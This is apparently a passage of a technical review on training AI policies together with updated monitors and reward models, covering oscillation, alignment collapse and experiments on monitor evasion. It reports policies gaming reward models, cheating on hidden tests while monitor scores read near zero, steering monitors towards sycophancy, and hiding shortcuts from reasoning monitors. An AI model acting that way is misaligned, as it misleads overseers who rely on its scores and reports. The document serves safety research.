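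The oscillation can also be hard to see in overall performance. In one run, the mix of strategies completed a cycle every 9.2 time units, while each side's average performance completed one every 4.6. For small oscillations, average performance also varied much less than the mix. A team that logs only the total share of violations caught may therefore see small, quick fluctuations while the policy moves back and forth between kinds of violation. Counting each kind separately would show the slower cycle.

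## When a stable loop settles on the monitor's errors

Penalties, partial refits, shorter delays and a well-chosen speed ratio can help a loop to settle, but none ensures that it settles on good behaviour. The loop is at rest when the policy has no gradient to follow towards a higher score and the monitor has none towards a lower error. True quality affects where it settles only through the labels, which cover only the outputs that the policy already produces.

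### A stable loop with a poor result

Suppose θ measures how much detail a policy puts into its answers, and the true quality of an answer is

U(θ) = 4θ − θ²

Quality peaks at 4 when θ = 2 and falls as answers get longer. The labels are correct, but the monitor is too simple to represent a peak. Its score is φθ, which can only rise or fall in proportion to detail. With a drift penalty of 0.1θ², the two objectives are

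J(θ, φ) = φθ − 0.1θ²

L(θ, φ) = ½(φθ − U(θ))²

The policy stops changing when φ = 0.2θ, and the monitor stops changing when φθ = U(θ), which means φ = 4 − θ. Both conditions hold at θ ≈ 3.33 and φ ≈ 0.67, where true quality is 2.2.

This loop passes every test in the earlier sections. The Jacobian has S = −0.2 − 11.1τ and D = 13.3τ, so the rest point is stable at every speed ratio. It is also a Nash equilibrium. The monitor's error there is zero because it scores the policy's answers at 2.2, which is their true value.

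At the rest point, the monitor's score matches the true quality but has the wrong slope. Adding detail would initially lower quality by 2.7 per unit while raising the score by 0.67 per unit, and only the drift penalty stops the policy from adding more. Changing the speed ratio cannot help, because it does not move the rest point.

A monitor with the more flexible score φ₁θ + φ₂θ² would learn U exactly if its data covered several levels of detail. The policy would then stop at θ ≈ 1.82, where quality is 3.97.

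### The leader's full gradient

The policy in this example treats the monitor as fixed. A policy that leads, in the Stackelberg sense, maximises F(θ) = J(θ, h(θ)), where h(θ) is the monitor's best response. By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · h′(θ)

There is usually no formula for h, but its slope follows from the fact that the monitor's loss is flat at h(θ) for every θ:

∂L/∂φ = 0 at φ = h(θ)

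Differentiating this equation with respect to θ, a step known as implicit differentiation, gives

L_φθ + L_φφ · h′(θ) = 0

where the subscripts mark second derivatives. Solving for h′(θ) and substituting it into the first equation gives

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ − (∂J/∂φ) · L_φθ / L_φφ

With many parameters, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the monitor's curvature matrix.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, the parameter-steering term, accounts for how the policy affects the monitor's next parameters. It is large when the score depends strongly on φ, when changing the policy shifts the monitor's data a lot, or when the monitor's loss is nearly flat.

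In the example, h(θ) = 4 − θ, so h′(θ) = −1. Since ∂J/∂φ = θ, the steering term is −θ. The full gradient is 4 − 2.2θ, which is zero at θ ≈ 1.82, the same point that the flexible monitor produced. At the stable rest point, the ordinary gradient is zero but the steering term is −3.3. Moving to 1.82 would raise the policy's payoff from 1.1 to 3.6 once the monitor had responded. The policy stays at the rest point because any move lowers its payoff until the monitor responds.

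### Why speed is enough in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game the policy gains what the monitor loses, so J and L are the same function. At the monitor's best response ∂L/∂φ is zero, so ∂J/∂φ is zero too, and the steering term vanishes however strongly the monitor reacts. A slow policy can therefore ignore the monitor's reaction and still follow the leader's full gradient, as long as the monitor is fast enough to stay at its best response. If the monitor lags, ∂J/∂φ is no longer zero, which is why anticipating the monitor stabilised the runaway game at every speed ratio.

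In a general-sum game, ∂J/∂φ need not be zero. For example, one of the monitor's parameters might be a constant that it adds to every score. The monitor sets this constant to make its scores accurate, but the policy would always gain from a higher one. The ordinary policy gradient is therefore incomplete even when the monitor has no tracking error.

Most reward models are in this position, as are some loops that look zero-sum. Fiez and colleagues point out that several adversarial training methods are really general-sum, often because developers have added a penalty or heuristic to one side's objective.

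### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues apply this derivation to iterated RLHF. They treat the policy as the leader, an approximation that suits loops where the reward model nearly converges between policy updates. They then turn the steering term into a correction to each output's score.

The correction uses the influence of an output y, which is the shift in the monitor's settled parameters if y gets slightly more weight in the training data:

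I(y) = −H⁻¹ · ∂ℓ(y)/∂φ

Here ℓ(y) is the monitor's error on y and H is its curvature matrix. Let g be the average slope of the score with respect to φ over all the policy's outputs. The effective reward is

r̃(y) = r(y) + g · I(y)

The second part measures how much training the monitor on y would raise the policy's average score. Standard methods use only r, but an ordinary training algorithm would follow the leader's full gradient if it used r̃ instead.

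Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy cannot separate true quality from the monitor's error, so it moves towards outputs that the monitor overrates, and retraining fails to bring it back. They describe this failure in two ways. In their summary, feedback on the exploited outputs reinforces the errors. In their step-by-step account, retraining corrects the errors, but by then the policy has moved on to outputs that the monitor has not yet learned to judge, so the loop need not settle.

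Their theorem is about a loop that does settle. The monitor's score is a weighted sum of the output's features. In each round, the policy moves to its exact best response, which is a multiple of the monitor's weight vector, and the monitor takes one training step on that output. This step can change the vector's length but not its direction, so the policy and monitor stay on the line set by the monitor's initial weights. If those weights are random, the best output almost certainly lies off that line. If the drift penalty is weak and the steps are small, the pair converges to a point beyond the best output on the line. Without weight decay, the equation for the stopping distance has the same form as in the example about detail.

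A simulation with a similar monitor had 50 features, only three of which affected quality. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy increasingly used the other 47, earning high scores while true quality dropped.

### Capacity and old data

In the ten-dimensional simulation from the first section, true quality reaches its peak of 10 at a target point, and the monitor is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The ordinary policy first approached the target and then drifted away.

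Gauthier and colleagues varied the monitor and its data to see when collapse occurs. With 256 units per layer, it largely disappeared. Enlarging the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent collapse, but keeping every sample, 20,000 by the end, brought the ordinary policy close to the target. Collapse was therefore most likely when the monitor was too limited to represent true quality or had lost most of what it had learned from earlier samples. Retraining does not always lead to collapse. In the *Cooper* experiment, the run that updated both models ended with the more accurate policy.

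### Foresighted policy optimization

To restore the missing term, Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds the correction to the policy's objective with an adjustable weight. The exact correction requires inverting the curvature matrix, which is impractical for a large monitor. Their "relaxed" version ignores the curvature, uses the monitor's current parameters instead of its settled ones, and replaces the average slope g with the slope for the output itself. For a monitor trained on squared error, the correction becomes

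−(r(y) − U(y)) · |∂r(y)/∂φ|²

The correction lowers the reward for overrated outputs and raises it for underrated ones. With this correction, the policy in the ten-dimensional simulation converged close to the target across five random seeds.

However, the formula contains U(y), the true quality. Developers who knew U could train the policy on it directly and would not need a monitor. The simulation therefore shows only that the correction works when U is known, not that foresight can make up for missing information.

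A second version, "lookahead", estimates the error from the monitor's own history. In its simplest form the correction is

r_new(y) − r_old(y)

which is the change in the output's score at the latest retraining. If retraining lowered the score, the monitor had probably overrated the output. In the language-model experiment below, the direction of the estimated error was right for 92.7% of candidate answers, and for 99.6% of those where the error was larger than the median.

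Lookahead can only detect errors that retraining has begun to correct. Its correction also shrinks as the loop settles, and is zero for every output once the monitor stops changing. The poor rest point in the example about detail would therefore still be a rest point under lookahead, although the correction might steer the monitor and policy away from such a point during training.

### The language-model experiment

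Gauthier and colleagues also tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. The monitor was a smaller reward model in which only the last layer was trainable. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short answers to one prompt and was trained to reproduce the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the original Llama supplied both the preference labels for the monitor and the true quality that the relaxed correction requires.

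The trained models then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Another language model judged the answers in pairs without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
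| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

General ability barely changed, with all three models scoring about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Lookahead, the only version that selects answers without using the true quality, has a small advantage (one-sided p = 0.029). The test accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs, and each method had only one run.

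The larger advantage of relaxed FPO is hard to interpret because of how the experiment defines quality. An answer's quality is 5 minus its average surprisal per token (roughly, per word fragment) under the frozen Llama, kept within limits. Surprisal is lower for more probable tokens, so this score rewards text that is likely under the original model, whether or not it is true. Relaxed FPO may have done well on TruthfulQA partly by keeping the policy close to the original model. A comparison with the original would have tested this, but Gauthier and colleagues compare only the three trained models.

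The judge's instructions to punish confident falsehoods also favoured caution. Relaxed FPO sometimes declined to answer. For example, when asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it replied that it could not provide information, while the standard model correctly answered that none do.

### Testing the premises

The derivation assumes that the monitor's loss is strongly convex, so that it has a single minimum and h(θ) is well defined. Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 points during the ten-dimensional simulation. The smallest curvature was negative at every point, and as low as −10.2, so the assumption failed at all of them.

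The relaxed correction and one that uses the full curvature matrix pushed the policy in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This supports ignoring the curvature, but it does not show that either version captures the policy's real effect on the monitor, because the derivation of the full-curvature version assumes the monitor is at a unique minimum.

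The premise is closer to holding in the language-model experiment, because the usual loss for pairwise preferences is convex when only the monitor's last layer is trainable. But such a monitor can only reweight a fixed set of features, so it may be unable to represent true quality. In the simulations, collapse was most likely when the monitor had this limitation.

The experiment matches the theory less closely in its timing. The monitor's learning rate was 2.5 times the policy's, and each model took one update every four prompts. A monitor that changes so little between policy updates is unlikely to be near its best response.

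### A policy that steers for its own ends

A leading policy maximises the score it will receive after the monitor has responded, which may differ from true quality. If the policy can predict the monitor's updates, it might use its outputs to steer them toward higher scores.

Gauthier and colleagues expect the opposite. They describe an optimal policy as naturally self-correcting, because it gains little from exploiting an error that the next retraining will remove. This argument is sound if the monitor minimises squared error on a representative sample of the policy's outputs and can freely add a constant to all scores. Once such a monitor has settled, its average score on those outputs equals the average label. A leading policy therefore maximises the average label, which is good if the labels are correct.

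When the labels are biased, foresight can make the outcome worse. Suppose a monitor cannot tell plain answers from flattering ones and gives both the same score φ. Plain answers have a true quality of 1, and labellers rate them 1. Flattering answers have a true quality of 0.5, but labellers rate them 1.2. If a share q of the answers is flattering, the monitor settles at

φ = 1 + 0.2q

A policy that treats φ as fixed gains nothing from flattery, so a small drift penalty keeps it at q = 0, but a policy that anticipates retraining raises q to 1, which halves true quality. With correct labels, the monitor would settle at 1 − 0.5q, and anticipating retraining would lead the policy away from flattery.

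Gauthier and colleagues raise the same worry. In discussing earlier work, they call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards overestimates. They also note that the exact correction gives a bonus to outputs that push the monitor to overrate them. An overrated output can also earn a bonus if training the monitor on it would raise the scores of the policy's other outputs.

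For a monitor trained on squared error, the relaxed correction cannot give such bonuses, because it multiplies the error by a squared slope, which is never negative. In that form, relaxed FPO penalizes overrated outputs but does not provide full foresight. This probably makes it safer than the theory behind it, as long as the estimate of true quality is good. The language-model experiment used pairwise preferences, where the correction multiplies the error by two different slopes, that of the answer's score and that of its lead over a reference answer. Their product can be negative, so an overrated answer could still earn a bonus.

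Another reason for doubt is Wang and colleagues' argument that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. In the games of Anil and colleagues, the prover that leads does best by revealing nothing, which is also a reason to be wary of foresight.

The steering term may be more useful as a measurement than as a training objective. Ordinary training can leave it well away from zero after the loop has settled, so Gauthier and colleagues suggest that auditors could use it to detect collapse in a deployed system without knowing the true quality, though they have not tested this. A large value would show that the policy could gain by steering the monitor, but auditors would still have to check whether the monitor's current scores were wrong.

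### When a quiet monitor is ambiguous

Developers often take a low risk score as a sign that training has worked. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested this assumption by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write short programs. The policy could see one test for each problem, and the other tests were hidden. Zhou and Tao counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

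The policy was trained against three monitors, with three random seeds for each. Two assess the policy's written reasoning, one at five points and the other at a single point. The third reads the policy's internal activations. All three had passed the same check beforehand, ranking a cheating answer above an honest one 73% to 78% of the time.

| Monitor | Typical score at the end | Share of programs that cheated, by run |
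|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, five points | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Reasoning, one point | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| Activations | Almost 0 | 95%, 97%, 96% |

Without a monitor, 98% of the programs cheated. The median score was zero in all six runs with a reasoning monitor, although the share of programs that cheated ranged from 9% to 94%. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed. Averages were no more informative. Among the three runs with the one-point monitor, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the other two.

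The activation monitor failed for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it at one position in the text, but the training program read it at another, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. A monitor's score can therefore be low because the policy behaves well, because the policy has changed in ways the monitor does not detect, or because the monitor is not working. Zhou and Tao could distinguish these cases only with the hidden tests.

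The three monitors were frozen, so the experiment does not show whether retraining would have restored the link between score and behaviour. The drift penalty was also weak, and cheating is common when that penalty is weak. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their training objective made a near-zero score easy to reach. With three runs per monitor, the results show that the same score can accompany very different behaviour, but not how often this happens.

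Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related result from a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

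If the signs in the solutions rose in proportion to the shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A team that tracked only the mentions would have recorded a large improvement. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run that no longer exposed the reasoning to this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

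## Experiments with monitors trained alongside language models

Zhou and Tao tested only frozen monitors, but other researchers have trained the same policy both with a frozen monitor and with an updated one. The frozen monitor usually did worse, sometimes much worse. In one study, however, the policy collapsed with an updated monitor too, and in another, updating the monitor made little difference once the developers had fixed a flaw in it.

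### Frozen against updated monitors

In the *Cooper* experiment, Hong and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems. Ten passes through the problems took about 195 policy steps. With a frozen reward model, the fall in accuracy described earlier began at around step 120, and final accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, was 29.7%. With one reward-model update per policy step, it was 58.05%. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with final scores of 20.7% for the frozen reward model and 34.9% for the updated one.

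A routine test of the monitor would not have predicted the benefit of updating it. On a fixed answer-checking benchmark, the reward model scored 89.4% before joint training and stayed close to 89.7% while it was being updated. Its judgement hardly improved in general, so the updates probably helped it judge the policy's latest outputs, which the benchmark did not contain.

Hong and colleagues also trained a policy directly on the rule-based checker's outputs, without a reward model. Averaged over five tests, this policy scored 57.5%, compared with 58.0% for the one trained with the updated reward model. Updating the reward model therefore prevented a collapse that training on the checker alone also avoided. A learned monitor would be more valuable on tasks that no rule can check, but *Cooper* can't yet be used on such tasks because it relies on the checker to select correct answers for its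 updates.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a much simpler monitor, which makes it possible to see what the updates changed. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer adults and children differently, using 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote. The monitor for each audience is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that an answer is a demonstration rather than the policy's own. The policy's reward is the logarithm of that probability. The regression uses only eight features of the answer (helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, the proportions of five topics, and length), together with their squares and products.

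The updated version refits the regression for every batch of policy outputs. Half the weight goes to the original data and half to outputs from the last 30 steps, with newer outputs counting for more. After 1,250 policy steps, a language model compared the policy's answers with those of the original Qwen model. The table gives the policy's win rate, excluding ties.

| Policy's starting point | Monitor sees length | Frozen monitor | Refitted monitor |
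|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The large gap in the top row came from answer length. The frozen monitor had learned to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480. By the end, the monitor scored the policy's answer above a demonstration in about 92% of random pairs. Once the policy's answers become longer than the demonstrations, a refitted monitor starts to give extra length lower scores. With refitting, answers averaged 648 tokens at the end, compared with 532 for the demonstrations.

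Without the length feature, refitting added about one percentage point, within the margin of error. Refitting also helped less when training started from the original model, because answer length then stayed close to that of the demonstrations even with a frozen monitor. In a direct comparison from that starting point, the policy with the refitted monitor won 53.4% of the time, too close to 50% to show which policy was better. Refitting's benefit thus depended on whether the frozen monitor had a flaw the policy could learn to exploit, and leaving out one bad feature helped about as much as refitting.

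Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability during training. Their monitor is a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, so it has a single best fit, and each refit moves it all the way there. These two properties bring it unusually close to the premises of Borkar's theorem. A large neural monitor has neither property, so the result is weak evidence about such monitors.

### An updated monitor that failed

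*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure with a policy that generates video instead of text. The policy is Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, and the monitor scores its partly generated videos as numerical codes, before they are decoded into images. Over 1,000 training steps against a frozen monitor, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, but the share of test videos with clear motion, one measure of quality, fell from 68% to 28%.

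Su and colleagues then updated the monitor throughout training. The share of moving videos rose to 84% or 90%, depending on the generator's learning rate, and then fell to 17% or 19%. Other measures, such as the consistency of the background from frame to frame, improved during this decline because a motionless video is perfectly consistent.

The cause was partly the generator's target, a fixed score of 0.9 from the monitor. The monitor could barely distinguish real videos from generated ones and gave both about 0.55, so the generator could never reach the target. Its loss therefore pushed it at every step, and the pair had no rest point. Su and colleagues replaced the fixed target with a relative one, which stops the push once a generated video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt. The push stopped on 44% of the generator's steps. After the same short period of training, 69%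 of videos had clear motion under the relative target and 57% under the fixed one.

Two more changes tied the loop to real data. The monitor also learned to rank good real videos above poor real ones, since otherwise it could learn only what makes a video look generated. The generator's loss gained a term that pulled the features of its videos towards those of real ones. With all these changes, the share of moving videos rose to 87% in the main comparison, or to 82–85% in the paper's list of individual runs. The generator had made at most about 300 updates by then, compared with about 550 in one of the runs that collapsed. It is therefore not known whether the improved loop stays stable for longer.

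### Opposite advice about speed

Researchers who train a monitor and a policy together worry that the monitor will be under-trained or too strong. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one monitor update per policy step leaves the monitor under-trained and its scores noisy, so they make three. Su and colleagues make five to ten for the same reason. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, make only 67 monitor updates during 1,000 policy updates because they worry that a monitor that is too strong will score every attempt badly, and uniformly low scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

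Wu and colleagues trained a policy to add chords to a melody while someone is playing it. If training rewards only harmony, the policy repeats a few safe chords. To counteract this, a monitor estimates the probability D that a chord sequence comes from a real song, and training adds −log(1 − D) to the reward.

For the first 200 policy updates, the monitor learns once every five. After that, it learns only when its part of the reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, is above 1. A reward of 1 corresponds to D = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the monitor stays frozen until the policy's chords look more real than not. This schedule produced 40 monitor updates in the first 200 policy updates and 27 in the remaining 800.

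The advice conflicts less than it seems to, because the studies also used different learning rates. Multiplying the nominal τ by the number of monitor updates per policy update gives a rough effective ratio.

| Policy's task | Monitor updates per policy update | Nominal τ | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music accompaniment | 0.067 | 180 | 12 |
| Reasoning from demonstrations | 3 | 2 | 6 |
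| Video generation | 5 to 10 | 1.5 | 7.5 to 15 |
| Mathematics (*RL Tango*) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

The table shows that the number of updates alone is a poor guide to which model is faster. The music monitor updates least often yet has one of the highest effective ratios, because its peak learning rate is 180 times the policy's. Three of the four studies have effective ratios between 6 and 15, but this does not establish a correct range. Modern optimisers rescale each update, the learning rates change during training, and the video monitor shares most of its network with the generator, so every generator update changes the monitor as well. *RL Tango* also trained successfully with a monitor that was slower than its policy.

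None of these studies isolates the effect of update speed. Wu and colleagues compared their method with training that had no such monitor. Over three random seeds, the monitor raised a diversity score from 20.9 to 25.5, close to the 27.9 of real songs, and slightly improved harmony. This is good evidence that the monitor helps, but it doesn't show whether the update schedule matters, because no run used the same monitor at a fixed update interval or froze it after the first phase. Fanconi and colleagues did not vary their three updates per step, and Su and colleagues give no comparison for their five to ten.

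The two failed video runs come closest to a test of relative learning speed. The generator's learning rate was 2.5 times as high in one run as in the other, so the nominal τ was 0.6 in that run and 1.5 in the other. Both collapsed, which suggests that a moderately faster monitor cannot prevent collapse in a loop without a rest point. The runs provide little evidence about how speed affects the time to collapse, because in the run with the slower generator, the first 200 steps trained only the monitor, and the paper reports no measurements between step 400, when 78% of videos still had clear motion, and step 750, when 19% did.

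### Buffers, clipping and averaging

Besides the extra monitor updates, Fanconi and colleagues use two stabilisers. A replay buffer mixes outputs from the 50 most recent batches into the monitor's training data, and clipping limits the reward for each token to a fixed range. The policy learns to reason from worked solutions. The monitor, a copy of the policy's base model, rates each token of a solution. It trains alone for 250 steps before the two train together for 400 steps.

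Fanconi and colleagues tested only the effect of clipping rewards. On grade-school math problems, a policy with 3 billion parameters reached 57% accuracy with rewards clipped at ±1, 54% at ±3, 58% at ±5, 52% at ±10 and 58% with no clipping. These figures show no trend, and they conclude that clipping matters little. But all of these runs also used the buffer and the extra monitor updates, which may have left few extreme scores to clip.

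Two other choices mattered far more, one of which was how to label the solutions. If every demonstration counts as good and every policy output as bad, the monitor can succeed by recognising the style of the demonstrations. Fanconi and colleagues instead count a policy's solution as good if its final answer matches the demonstration's. In a similar test with another small model, this raised accuracy from 31% to 56%.

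The other was how often the monitor gives a score. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of problem, one score at the end of a solution led to 85.8% accuracy, a score every 15 tokens to 78.8%, and a score for every token to 38.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations gave 70.1%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the poor result with dense scores to the monitor's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. In terms of tracking theory, the monitor was too noisy for the policy to learn from, and a monitor that learned faster would not have reduced the noise.

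Their results can also hide late instability. They checked each run every 100 steps and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but a run that peaked at step 200 and then collapsed would look the same in the results as one that settled.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine a two-phase schedule like that of Wu and colleagues with a more selective buffer, which keeps suspicious outputs that the monitor still fails to detect and discards those it now recognises easily. The policy also trains against a running average of the monitor's parameters, similar to the average that GAN developers keep of the generator's weights. Each update gives the latest parameters a weight of 0.5%.

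If this average changes once per policy update, the scores the policy receives reflect monitor parameters that are about 200 updates old on average. The averaging is meant to prevent oscillation, but it does so by adding delay. Haskovec's results suggest that the averaging is less risky than a fixed delay of 200 updates, because its delays are distributed exponentially.

After this adversarial stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the monitor and use it to train a new policy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the policy gave in to a user's wrong opinion in 36.4% of test cases, compared with 67.6% after training against the reward model alone. Like the frozen verifiers of Anil and colleagues, this monitor relies on the breadth of its earlier training instead of continuing to learn as the policy changes.

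### A guard classifier with a convergence theorem

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, train a guard classifier together with a generator of training examples. The generator takes a text labelled safe or unsafe and writes a new one in a chosen language that should keep the same label. It learns to write texts that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier learns from those texts. With the generator as θ and the classifier as φ, the game is

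min over φ, max over θ of E[−log p_φ(y | x)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here y is the correct label of text x, and the last term penalises the generator for drifting from a reference version p_ref. Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that, for a suitable β, alternating best responses converge to it at a linear rate, so the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

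The proof treats each player's strategy as a whole probability distribution, which the player can change freely. In that space the objective is convex for one player and concave for the other. In the space of network weights it is neither. The proof also assumes that each player finds its exact best response in every round. For the generator, this is

p_new(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · p_φ(y | x)^(−1/β)

so texts become more common the less probability the classifier gives to their correct label.

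A small example shows why β must be suitable. Suppose that every text uses one of two phrasings, A or B, and that the reference generator writes 90% of unsafe texts with A and 90% of safe texts with B. Let p be the share of unsafe texts that use A, which by symmetry is also the share of safe texts that use B, and let u = ln(p/(1 − p)). If there are equally many safe and unsafe texts, a classifier that fits them exactly gives a text with phrasing A the probability p of being unsafe. The generator's best response then changes u to

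u_new = u_ref − u/β

Each round multiplies the deviation from the rest point by −1/β. The loop gain is therefore 1/β, where it was ρ for the monitor that developers refitted in full, and the loop converges only if β is above 1. With β = 2, the share p goes from 90% to 75%, 84% and 80%, and settles at 81%, where the classifier still gets about 19% of texts wrong. With β = 0.5, p goes from 90% to 10%, 99.9% and almost zero, as the generator keeps swapping the two phrasings.

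The algorithm that Deng and colleagues use departs from the theorem's assumptions. The generator learns from a finite set of pairs, each with one text that fooled the classifier and one that did not. The classifier restarts from its original parameters in each round and trains on the seed data plus every synthetic text that any earlier version misclassified. Keeping the old texts should reduce the swapping of phrasings, for the same reason that it ended the thirty-day cycle. The theorem gives a reason such a loop could settle, but it does not guarantee that this one will, because it does not cover these features.

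The resulting classifier has half a billion parameters. Across six benchmarks in four languages, it outperformed guard models of similar size by more than 20% on average and larger ones by about 10%. These scores show that the loop produced useful training data. Testing whether later rounds still helped would require comparing versions of the classifier from different rounds.

### Telling progress from cycling

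In cross-play, developers save every version of the monitor and the policy, then test each monitor against each policy. An ordinary training log covers only the pairs that trained together, which may not be enough to distinguish real progress from cycling through the same strategies.

Suppose we alternate between training a monitor and training a policy, producing three versions of each. Each policy evades the monitor it trained against, and each new monitor catches the previous policy. The table shows the share of violations caught in two hypothetical training loops.

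| | Cycling: policy 1 | Cycling: policy 2 | Cycling: policy 3 | Progress: policy 1 | Progress: policy 2 | Progress: policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitor 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitor 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

During training, monitor 1 is paired with policy 1, monitor 2 with policies 1 and 2, and monitor 3 with policies 2 and 3. The logged catch rates are therefore 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% and 0% in both loops. The loops differ when monitor 3 is paired with policy 1. In the cycling loop, monitor 3 catches none of policy 1's violations, because it has gone back to checking for the violation that monitor 1 checked for, as in the two-violation game. In the other loop, it still catches all of them.

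Cross-play also shows when further rounds stop helping. In the cross-play tables of *FORK* (November 2026), most of the gains came in the early rounds, followed by a plateau. A plateau may mean that the monitor has learned to catch everything that matters, or that the policy has stopped finding new kinds of violation, in which case the monitor could still fail against a different policy. Testing the saved monitors on violations from an unrelated source would help distinguish the two.

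Fanconi and colleagues ran a related test across models instead of across rounds. They used monitors that had trained with Llama3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B to choose the best of 16 answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points higher than with a random choice in all 18 combinations of monitor and task, so the monitors had evidently learned more than patterns specific to the models they trained with. Choosing among finished answers is an easier test than training, though, because the policy can't adapt to the monitor.

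### When both sides want the same thing

Cycling requires some conflict between the learners. If both climb the same function F(θ, φ), with one parameter each, the Jacobian has rows (F_θθ, F_θφ) and (τF_θφ, τF_φφ), where subscripts again mark second derivatives. The expression under the square root in the formula for the eigenvalues is then

(F_θθ − τF_φφ)² + 4τF_θφ²

This is never negative, so the eigenvalues are real and the pair cannot rotate around a rest point at any speed ratio. With small enough steps, F also keeps rising until the learners stop changing.

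In the experiment in *The Oversight Game* (October 2025), the two sides have aligned incentives, and joint learning settled in all ten runs. With only ten runs, the failure rate could still be up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Developers of a safety monitor also can't take aligned incentives for granted, because they need the monitor most when the policy gains from behaviour that the monitor should flag.

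### The missing experiment

To test the theory's predictions about the speed ratio with language models, researchers would have to run the same loop at several values of τ with everything else unchanged. The experiments above instead compare no updates with some updates, or one complete method with another.

Most of the runs are also short. Joint training lasted about 195 policy steps in *Cooper*, 400 in the reasoning study, 1,000 in the music study, and 1,250 in the conversation study. An oscillation with a period of 500 steps would not complete one cycle in either of the two shorter runs and would look like a steady trend. The language models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Larger policies may find a monitor's flaws sooner.

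Many of the results also come from a single run per setting. In Zhou and Tao's runs, the random seed alone changed the outcome greatly, so a modest difference between two single runs could be due to chance. The collapses described here are too large to explain that way, but a half-point gain, like *Cooper*'s over the rule-based checker, could be due to chance.

Compute is not the main obstacle, at least for small models. A complete run of Su and colleagues' method took about two hours on four H100 chips, or about 8 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing four speed ratios with five seeds each would take about 160 GPU-hours, and somewhat more if extra monitor updates were used to reach the higher ratios.

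## Running a monitor that is continually updated

Operators have to choose a monitor's settings without an experiment that directly compares speed ratios, but theory and smaller studies support some choices. Below, "proved" means that a theorem supports the choice under stated premises, "tested" means that researchers compared it with an alternative in training runs or simulations, and "inferred" means that it extends results from simpler cases.

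### Should the score reward the policy?

If the monitor's score is part of the policy's reward, training pushes the policy towards good scores in whatever way is easiest. In Zhou and Tao's runs, typical scores ended near zero whether the policy cheated rarely or almost always, so developers who train on a score should judge the result by some other measure (tested).

One way to run a continually updated monitor is to run two monitors and never use the scores of one of them in the reward (inferred). *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* similarly favours, for agents that keep learning after release, giving a trusted monitor fixed weights and keeping its scores away from the agent, because learning from those scores would in effect train the agent to bypass the monitor. The post leaves open how hard this separation would be to maintain.

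Developers can still act on what they find without turning it into a reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company saw signs of reward hacking in a training run, returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, and changed the training environments before continuing. Choosing between checkpoints also selects for policies that look good to the monitor, but only weakly, because a choice among eight checkpoints passes on at most three bits of information about the monitor, while a reward passes on a number for every output.

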